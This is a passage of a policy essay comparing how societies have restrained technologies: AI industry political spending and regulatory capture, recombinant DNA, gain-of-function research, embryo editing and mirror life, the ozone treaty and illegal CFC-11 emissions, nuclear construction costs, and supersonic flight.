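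The group's most prominent success was the defeat of Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. But his supporters at Public First had outspent it, so money alone cannot explain why he lost. The race also hurt the group, because Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect and endorsed the kind of state rules its funders oppose. An allied committee helped spend about $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost, although President Trump had won the state by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

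The industry also did not get the federal law it wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the objections of a large trade group, and that the leading House sponsor was rewriting her bill so that it would not override stronger state laws.

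Colorado weakened its AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but there is no sign that super PAC spending did.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the donors' intent is clear, but their effect on policy is not. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so an industry that wants no new federal rules needs only 41 reliable allies. If Congress passes nothing, it is hard to tell whether the donations blocked a bill or it would have failed anyway.

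### When companies want to be regulated

Companies sometimes ask for regulation. They may prefer one predictable rule to many, or sell a product that meets the new standard, as DuPont did when it came to support limits on CFCs. They may also expect the rule to hurt their competitors more than it hurts them. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that even useful rules can have this effect. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe more easily than small ones, and many small American banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010 brought expensive new requirements.

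A regulator's power can make it worth capturing. If it has to approve every new product, established companies may press it to make approval slow and expensive. Slow, expensive approval still restrains the technology somewhat, but it protects the companies that drive the loop and keeps out competitors that might have offered something safer.

Critics suspect Anthropic of such motives, according to Citation Needed. The company's support for stricter laws is consistent with both sincere concern and an interest in rules it can afford to follow. Its campaign is not an outside check, because an AI company largely pays for it. A resulting law could be an outside check. It would still bind Anthropic if the company changed its mind, as it did about its earlier pledge to pause development.

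An industry whose members disagree is also harder to organise than Stigler's theory suggests. The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as backing opposite positions on state laws. Other industries may also oppose the regulated one. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal of the American airbag rule after a suit by parties including State Farm, an insurer with a financial interest in fewer injuries.

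### Remedies

The remedy with the best evidence is to stop regulated firms from choosing and paying their own inspectors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement. For a randomly selected group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made several changes at once, it does not show which mattered most.

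Separating promotion from regulation removes an obvious conflict, but an agency's habits can take years to change. The commission that investigated the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, more than four years after the split. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, but the agency still relied heavily on Boeing two decades later.

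Stable funding protects a regulator from budget cuts by the industry's political allies, but the source of the funding matters. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, and the agency agreed to decide on applications by set deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter and two colleagues found that medicines approved just before a deadline more often turned out to have serious safety problems. The agency disputed their data.

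Many governments make officials wait before they take a job in the industry they regulated. The findings on patent examiners support such waiting periods, but they may also drive away good recruits and remove a reason to be strict. In a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who later joined firms defending the agency's targets had on average won tougher penalties, perhaps because this showed off their skill.

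Disclosure makes influence easier to oppose. OpenAI's employees could object to Brockman's donation because it was on the public record. But nonprofits like those affiliated with both AI networks don't have to name their donors. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), by the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center, accuses two super PACs in the Leading the Future network of using shell companies to hide how they spent their money.

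Citizens who can sue a regulator can also correct it, as the Calvert Cliffs case shows, though companies can sue too. Several independent regulators are harder to capture than one. Federal examiners caught problems that state banking examiners had let pass, and American states passed AI laws while Congress did not. If a federal law overrode all stricter state rules, an industry would have to win over only Congress.

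## Professional norms and control of funding: the life sciences

A company can use its sales revenue to pay lobbyists and lawyers to fight its regulator. Researchers in a young field usually have no product to sell. They depend on grants and on the good opinion of the colleagues who review their applications and papers, so their profession can sometimes restrain them without any law.

### How a norm holds without a law

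Suppose forty laboratories in the world can do a certain experiment, and most of the people in charge of them think it is too dangerous. A researcher who wants to do it anyway needs a funder, a laboratory and a journal, and later she will need a job from people who disapprove of what she did. If she can't publish the result, it does little for her career. Most of the people in charge trained in one another's laboratories, so they tend to worry about the same dangers, and the field is so small that they soon hear if someone does the experiment.

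These checks fail when researchers don't need their colleagues' approval. In 2016 a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by mail for about $100,000. Tonix, an American company that wanted to develop a vaccine, paid for the work. Two journals rejected the paper, but *PLOS ONE* published it in 2018, which shows that a norm enforced by journals fails if even one of them is willing to publish.

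Cheap mail-order DNA also lets in newcomers who never learned the norm. A government can still regulate the sellers. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) calls them the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. From 13 October 2026, an American standard calls for sellers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. At the start of that month, the government had not yet issued its promised guidance on how to do this. The checkpoint will also matter less if more laboratories buy benchtop machines to make their own DNA.

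### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford, Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and their colleagues showed that bacteria would copy it. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Stanford's Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and putting DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

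The moratorium lasted seven months. On 24 February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They were mostly American scientists, with some company and government representatives and 16 journalists, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025). They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. The riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

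The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. An institution that ignored them could lose its grants, although they were not law. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that they cover a whole institution, including projects that NIH does not fund.

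The guidelines affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. They required a laboratory of the most secure kind for work with natural human DNA, so in September 1978 a Harvard group under Walter Gilbert took its experiment to a British military site at Porton Down. The Californian company Genentech faced looser rules because it built the gene from chemicals, and it announced its success that same month.

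NIH loosened the guidelines in several steps from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions. Tests had shown that the weakened bacteria survived poorly in the human gut, and nobody had fallen ill. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing what remains of the guidelines, after nearly 50 years, with a policy on all biohazards. The new policy would still bind institutions only as a condition of their funding, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026).

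The self-reinforcing loop had barely started in 1974. A handful of laboratories had mastered the method, and nobody sold anything made with it. Stanford applied for a patent that November, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. The moratorium also came from the people driving the loop, so it was not an outside check. NIH was only partly an outside body. It could cut off a laboratory's money, but it was also funding the field's growth and let researchers draft its rules. David Hogness, who chaired the drafting subcommittee, was using the method himself to study fruit-fly genes. Time's *DOOMSDAY* quotes the biologist Jonathan King, who compared the arrangement to "having the chairman of General Motors write the specifications for safety belts."

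People often cite Asilomar as an example of successful restraint, but its critics think it mainly kept legislators away. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill for a national biology commission like the one for atomic energy. Scientists lobbied against the bill and could point to the guidelines as proof that it was unnecessary. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that Kennedy put off action in September and the legislation died in a House committee, partly because two chairmen disliked each other. The guidelines probably helped defeat the bill, but they were not the only reason it failed.

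In February 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, passed a law that made the NIH guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the work. Some researchers left while the city and Congress were still arguing. According to Xconomy, the Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis moved his experiments to a laboratory in New York State, and the company Biogen started out in Geneva.

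The critics also object to what the organisers left off the agenda. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists turned a broad public question into a technical one about laboratory safety, which they were best placed to answer. The meeting did not deal with altering human beings or with biological weapons. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, had set up an organisation the year before to develop such weapons in secret, partly with the new methods. The participants also did not design rules for industry, which, according to OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom*, came later.

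The 150 participants may have needed a narrow agenda to reach agreement in less than four days. But Asilomar is weak evidence that a profession can give something up. The participants agreed to postpone experiments that most of them expected to do eventually, and they were doing them within a few years.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. NIH had paid for both projects. Such experiments are called gain-of-function research. Supporters say this work shows which mutations to watch for and helps in designing vaccines. Opponents fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic, and argue that safer methods could answer many of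 the same questions.

Influenza researchers observed a voluntary pause for about a year from January 2012, then resumed. An American advisory board had asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave crucial details out of the two papers, but it changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and the journals published them.

In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects it thought the pause covered. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review such projects case by case before funding them. No other department set up a review of this kind.

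The effect of a funding rule depends on how it defines the research it covers. In one NIH-funded experiment in Wuhan, China, researchers took spike proteins, which help a virus bind to its host, from eight coronaviruses and put them into a bat coronavirus. Some critics think the pause should have covered this experiment. NIH reportedly decided that it didn't, and others defend that decision because the bat virus could infect human cells even without the new proteins. The dispute mattered more once people suspected that the covid-19 pandemic had started in a laboratory, which nobody has proved or ruled out.

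A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and demanded a new policy within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed the deadline. The government released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for experiments that could, for example, help a pathogen spread or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. A new independent board will review doubtful cases. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

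In early October 2026 the system was not yet working. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency had flagged would stay paused until the board was set up and the agency had issued guidance. The board was due by 18 October and the guidance in mid-November, though another passage in the policy allows until January. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology has complained that the categories are too broad and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

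The self-reinforcing loop in this field is weak. An altered virus is not a tool for making the next one, and nobody buys it, so the field grows about as fast as its grants. Funders can therefore slow it substantially. The 2014 funding pause was also a more external check than Asilomar, because the virologists had not chosen it and could not end it. But it only delayed some projects for about three years and did not cap the field's growth.

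Officials admit in a footnote to the 2026 policy that stopping privately funded work would require a new statute. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, according to an estimate quoted by the Congressional Research Service, though most of it is harmless by this definition. A university that takes federal money must report dangerous work even when others fund it, or risk losing its grants, but a company that has never had a federal grant risks little more than being refused one later.

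### Editing human embryos

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, came into use in 2012–13. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on, whereas a change to a patient's cells dies with the patient. In December 2015 scientists at a summit in Washington said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with such births until they understood the risks better and there was broad agreement in society. The academies that convened the summit had no regulatory power (Genetic Literacy Project, *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down*, 2015).

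He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist trained as a physicist, broke this norm in 2018. He announced the birth of twin girls from embryos that he said he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators found that he had raised the money himself and evaded supervision. Several American scientists had known of his plans or of the pregnancy, but none went public, and the norm had not given them anyone to report him to.

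Once the births were known, scientists condemned He almost unanimously, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting an edited embryo a separate crime. Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, reports that He is free and doing gene-editing research again, without government support.

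Nobody has confirmed another such birth outside his project. But few doctors would have wanted to try even without a norm against it, because an embryo may lose a whole chromosome when the original form of CRISPR cuts its DNA. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two new studies of embryos that used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. One biologist told Hunt that she had considered editing embryos a non-starter six years earlier, but that it might now become possible. Large obstacles remain, but the technical risks will soon deter fewer doctors, so preventing such births will depend more on the norm.

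At least two American companies are working towards embryo editing. Origin Genomics in New York tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, and Preventive in San Francisco has similar aims. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a couple who gave Origin three embryos and also invested in it. The wife carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gives lack of medical need as one reason against editing. Most couples with an inherited disease can have their embryos tested and implant a healthy one, but this couple obtained only one healthy embryo after several rounds of treatment and then lost the pregnancy.

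In May 2025 three organisations, including the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the trade body for gene and cell therapy, called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) sets out their view that the method is far too risky and ethically fraught. Their members also have an interest in protecting ordinary gene therapies, which could be discredited if heritable editing badly injured a child. The call has no legal force. The three organisations repeated it six months later, after press reports about companies pursuing such editing, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

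Laws are the stronger restraint. About 70 countries forbid editing embryos to produce children. The US Congress does not let the Food and Drug Administration consider an application to try it, and Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to produce enough data to change legislators' minds. Since 1996, Congress has also barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, so Origin and Preventive have no federal grants for this work that NIH could threaten to withdraw. The bioethicist Alta Charo fears that if the companies cannot work at home, patients will travel to clinics in countries with looser rules.

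Gene editing as a whole is in a self-reinforcing loop, because approved treatments for sickle cell disease and other illnesses attract money for better editing tools. There is no such loop yet for edited babies, because nobody can legally sell the service. The restraint on editing embryos does not slow the wider loop and was never meant to. As the tools get safer, the safety argument against editing embryos gets weaker, and defenders of the norm will have to rely more on objections to inherited changes themselves, including the fear of designer babies.

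### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life uses only one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise the normal forms, so they might hardly affect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it, and recommended that nobody make one.

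Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror life and gave it up. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund the creation of mirror organisms. More than 150 experts discussed the danger at the Institut Pasteur in June 2025, and scientists in Manchester and at the US National Academies held further meetings. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, with government action to follow. The United States has already gone further with its policy of July 2026, which counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research that federal agencies may not fund.

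The remaining dispute is about which research to restrict. A ban on finished organisms would barely affect researchers today, because mirror life is at least a decade away, according to a policy brief from the United Nations University. But chemists have already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and mirror molecules are attractive as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. If that work continues, the remaining steps to an organism will get cheaper, and more people will be able to take them. If governments restrict the components, they may lose useful medicines to prevent something that nobody is trying to build. *Nature* published a commentary by Ting Zhu and a news article on the question in September 2025, and *Mirror Life* (2025) lists both.

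No self-reinforcing loop is currently driving work towards mirror organisms, though one could form around their components if mirror drugs sell well. The first restraint came from researchers. They had no income from mirror life to protect, and some gave up a project of their own, so their warning is more credible than an industry's promise to regulate itself. It will take years to learn whether the restraint works, because for now mirror organisms would be too hard to make even without it.

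### Early restraint and other people's money

Research is easiest to restrain before anyone depends on it. When Paul Berg's group called for a pause in some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, it needed the cooperation of only a few laboratories, which lost some months of work. By the time Senator Edward Kennedy's bill to regulate the research came up three years later, universities had large projects to defend and Genentech was in business. The scientists who warned about mirror life acted at an even earlier stage of research and have met less resistance. The norm against editing embryos was also set early, but it failed to stop He Jiankui three years later because he needed neither a grant nor his colleagues' consent.

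Funders control only those they pay, so a government that refuses to fund a risky field may lose influence over it. This happened with embryo research in the United States, where private investors now pay for research that NIH may not fund. The 2026 policy could have the same effect abroad. It ends American grants for life-science research in "countries of concern", which keeps American money out of dangerous experiments there but also removes any conditions attached to that money. Britain avoided this problem with a 1990 law that requires a licence for any embryo research, whoever pays for it.

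All four fields had little or no sales revenue when the restraint began. The same is true of geoengineering and of vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, both of which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists among the opportunities people have passed up. Professional norms and funding rules have not yet restrained a technology whose own revenue pays for its next version.

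## Phase-outs, licensing and bans: ozone, nuclear power and supersonic flight

The companies that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), unlike most life scientists, paid for their growth out of sales. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled the spray from aerosol cans and formed the bubbles in foam. Between 1960 and 1974, world output of the two main kinds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, doubled about every six years. Then the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits off their chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light.

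The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. By 1982 world output had fallen by about a quarter. But the bans did not cover other uses, such as air conditioning, foam and cleaning electronic circuits, and by 1987 output was almost back to its 1974 level.

### A schedule that governments kept tightening

In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs in all uses. British scientists had reported two years earlier that much of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared every spring, but researchers had not yet proved that CFCs were the cause. The first version required only a 50 percent cut, too little to stop chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. It also committed the members to review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. They could then speed up the cuts by a two-thirds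 vote that bound everyone, without each parliament having to ratify a new treaty, so an otherwise slow institution could react faster.

| Agreed at | Limit for rich countries | Limit for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by 1998 | The same, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 | Zero by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero by 1996 | Zero by 2010 |

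The UN Environment Programme counted about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs in 1986, weighted by the harm each kind does to ozone, and about 35,000 tonnes in 2006, a fall of 97%. By 2010, reported production for uses that release CFCs into the air was zero.

A country outside the treaty could have made CFCs for everyone else. To prevent this, members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990. In 1993 they also stopped selling CFCs to non-members and importing refrigerators and other goods containing the gases from them. Non-members lost another customer each time a country joined. South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods, joined in 1992. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade limits did much to make membership worldwide.

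Poorer countries objected that they would have to pay for a problem others had caused. China and India stayed out until the London meeting set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since paid out several billion dollars. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty, so factories cannot legally avoid its rules by moving to another country.

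Chemical companies also came to have a stake in the phase-out. DuPont, an American company that sold CFCs under the name Freon, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back around 1980, when it stopped expecting stricter rules. Few customers would pay several times as much for a substitute while CFCs were legal. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986 and promised in March 1988 to stop making CFCs.

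The treaty thereby started a second loop. Because the cuts had fixed dates, companies could count on a market for substitutes and invested in them. Each substitute that worked made the next cut cheaper, so governments could agree on an earlier deadline, which enlarged the market again. Customers also helped, as when some electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards with water or do without cleaning.

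The policy scholar Edward Parson, who studied the negotiations for *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), argues that companies made most of their progress on substitutes after the Montreal Protocol had given them a reason to look. He therefore doubts the claim, sometimes made, that the treaty succeeded only because DuPont already had something better to sell. If he is right, the treaty created much of the business interest that later supported it, and the lack of a ready substitute is a weaker argument against a phase-out than it seems.

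The substitutes needed controls of their own. The most common early ones, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still damage ozone, though less. Rich countries finished phasing them out in 2020, and developing countries have until 2030. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* shows that emissions of one HCFC rose again during the phase-out. The next generation of substitutes do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut those as well.

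### The illegal CFC-11

The treaty relies on governments to report how much their factories produce. For CFC-11, these reports showed almost no production after 2006. But scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs a network of stations that sample the air, noticed that the gas was not disappearing as fast as it should.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated emissions by comparing how much CFC-11 breaks down each year with how much the total in the air falls. The air held about 5.5 million tonnes in the 2000s, and a molecule lasts 57.5 years on average, so about 96,000 tonnes broke down each year. The total was falling by only 0.85% a year, or about 47,000 tonnes, so roughly 49,000 tonnes must have been entering the air. Their fuller model gave 54,000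 tonnes. Most of this was expected, because old foam and refrigerators slowly leak. After 2012, however, the total fell only half as fast. They estimated that emissions had risen to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, a quarter more than before.

A slower decline could also mean that the gas was breaking down more slowly, for example because winds in the stratosphere had changed. Montzka and his co-authors therefore compared concentrations in the two hemispheres. Factories and old equipment are mostly in the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so higher emissions widen the gap between north and south. The gap had grown by 50%. In their simulations, changes in the winds could account for at most half of the apparent rise in emissions.

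Old foam was also an unlikely source, because it would have had to release its gas at twice the rate of 15 years earlier. Samples from a station on Mauna Loa, in Hawaii, suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. From 2013, the station's autumn samples contained extra CFC-11 whenever they contained industrial pollutants that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, a pattern absent in earlier years.

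*A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) reports measurements from stations closer to the source, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Eastern China accounted for around 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. Investigators in China had meanwhile found factories that made the gas illegally or used it to blow insulating foam. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said foam makers told its staff that CFC-11 was cheaper than the permitted HCFC, which the treaty was itself making scarcer.

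The Chinese government then cracked down on producers, as Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* describes. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to near their 2008–2012 average, and eastern China accounted for about 60% of the drop, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*.

The violation was small compared with what the treaty had achieved, since the extra 13,000 tonnes a year was less than 4% of the 350,000 tonnes emitted annually in the late 1980s. But the evidence was published more than five years after the illegal emissions began. Nobody has located the source of the remaining 40% of the rise, partly because monitoring stations cover only some regions. The rules also let companies make CFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*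 points to growing emissions from that exempt production. The treaty's own reporting would probably have taken much longer to reveal the cheating, so scientists who were measuring the air independently deserve part of the credit.

### Nuclear power gets dearer with experience

American utilities stopped ordering reactors even though nuclear regulation, unlike the Montreal Protocol, never set a date for production to end. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the construction costs of 107 American plants and found that costs rose as the country built more nuclear capacity, the reverse of the usual experience curve. With each doubling of total capacity, the cost per watt rose by a factor of about 2.15, so three doublings would raise it about tenfold.

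An average across reactor designs could have hidden progress within each one, so the researchers also looked separately at the four designs that American utilities had built most. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant built was the cheapest.

A utility needed one licence to build a plant and another to run it, and in the 1960s and 1970s it often started building with much of the design unfinished. When regulators issued a new requirement, engineers had to redraw the plans, and workers sometimes had to tear out what they had just installed. Regulators had reasons for these changes. In 1975, for instance, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems at once because their cables ran close together. But the changes also delayed construction, and every month of delay added interest on the money already spent.

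Opponents could add to the delay. On Long Island, a utility finished the Shoreham plant in the 1980s, but the county and then the state of New York refused to help plan an evacuation. The plant cost about $6 billion, against an original estimate of under $100 million, and closed without ever selling power commercially.

Nuclear power also faced economic problems at the time. After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity demand grew much more slowly than utilities had planned for, and inflation and high interest rates made large projects more expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Many of those cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident cannot have started the decline.

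### How much regulation explains

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. In the United States, costs fell through the early demonstration plants, then rose steeply for reactors begun after about 1967. Costs rose much less in most of the other countries, and fell in South Korea. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to get more expensive. All seven countries had safety regulators and most built similar reactors, which suggests that the way a country regulates and organises construction affects costs.

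Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that the comparison was misleading. It used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest and so make plants that take ten years to build look cheaper than they were. They also objected to counting small early demonstration reactors, which make the American starting point look expensive and so create an apparent early fall in cost. And the South Korean figures came from the industry, without an independent audit. Eash-Gates and colleagues likewise note that verified cost data from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing. The steep rise in American costs is not in dispute, but the best evidence that other countries avoided such a rise is the hardest for outsiders to check.

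To divide the American cost increase by cause, Eash-Gates and colleagues first compared the costs of a standard Westinghouse plant in 1976 and 1987 across 61 categories. Indirect expenses, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the rise, although the reactor design had stayed the same. A 1988 government cost report attributed the rise to new safety rules, but also to the owners' hurried reactions to them, constant redesign, strict quality checks and low worker morale.

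A study of nuclear construction costs looked closely at the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Between 1976 and 1987, the speed at which workers installed concrete fell by half, and for steel it fell by 40%. A survey at six sites found that workers were unproductive for three quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for materials or tools, or because too many crews shared a space. From then until 2017, costs rose mainly because of a new design that cooled the reactor without pumps in an emergency but needed a steel shell five times as thick.

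The researchers attributed about 30% of the containment building's total cost increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site, about 30% to research and redesign, and the other 40% to workers getting slower for reasons such as poor management. The first figure applies only to that building, which made up just 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, though people sometimes quote it as regulation's share of the cost of nuclear power. It probably understates regulation's share even for that building, because safety was one of the reasons for the redesign.

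At the other extreme, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that safety oversight has made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. One of its sources, a 2017 paper by Peter Lang, estimates that nuclear power might now cost a tenth as much if builders had kept cutting costs through experience as they did in the 1960s. Lang extrapolates from a few early years, when manufacturers sold some plants at a fixed price and lost heavily on them. His estimate also counts the effects of bad management, expensive financing and slow crews as effects of regulation. The evidence supports a large role for regulation, above 30% for the containment building, but nobody has a reliable figure for whole plants.

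Recent projects suggest that lighter opposition would not be enough on its own. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had the support of state politicians and a reformed licence that covered both building and operation. Their cost still rose from an estimated $14 billion to about $35 billion by the time the second reactor started in 2024. At Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina, workers installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed. The South Carolina project's owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

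AI Impacts adds that blocking a technology's use also slows its improvement, because builders get less practice. This probably helps explain the high cost of Vogtle, where crews and suppliers had almost no recent experience. It cannot explain why costs rose fastest in the 1970s, when American companies were building more reactors than ever.

### What the restraint cost

When a country decides not to build a nuclear plant, it usually burns more coal or gas. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. Each nuclear plant that a utility cancelled in favour of coal therefore led to more deaths, though nobody could identify the people who died as a result.

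Germany is the easiest case to measure because it shut down working reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared the country's electricity supply after 2011 with a simulation in which the reactors kept running. In the first version of their study, published in 2019, they estimated that coal replaced much of the lost output and that the additional pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. AI Impacts estimates that the countries that avoided nuclear power lose 1,000 to 10,000 lives and $1 billion to $10 billion a year as a result.

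Lang's estimate is far higher, at up to 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2015. It assumes that reactors would have kept spreading and getting cheaper at the pace of the 1960s, which few technologies manage for half a century. None of these figures subtracts the accidents that stricter rules may have prevented. Even the low estimates are large, however, and the people harmed had little say. AI Impacts notes that regulators get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, but get hardly any credit if it goes well and aren't held responsible for refusing something good. An agency with those incentives can be effective at slowing a technology even when slowing it is a mistake.

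### Supersonic flight

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner to compete with the British-French Concorde. The government paid most of the development cost, and Boeing won the contract in 1966. The main objection was the sonic boom. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a cone of compressed air behind it, and everyone the cone passes over hears a bang. For the aircraft of the time, people would hear it across a strip an estimated 40 to 60 miles wide and as long as the supersonic part of the flight.

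In 1964, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested people's tolerance of sonic booms by sending eight a day over Oklahoma City for six months. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the share of residents who felt they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, while the share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37% to 56%. The FAA presented the 73% as a success, but the trend mattered more for a permanent service because it suggested that people would not get used to the noise.

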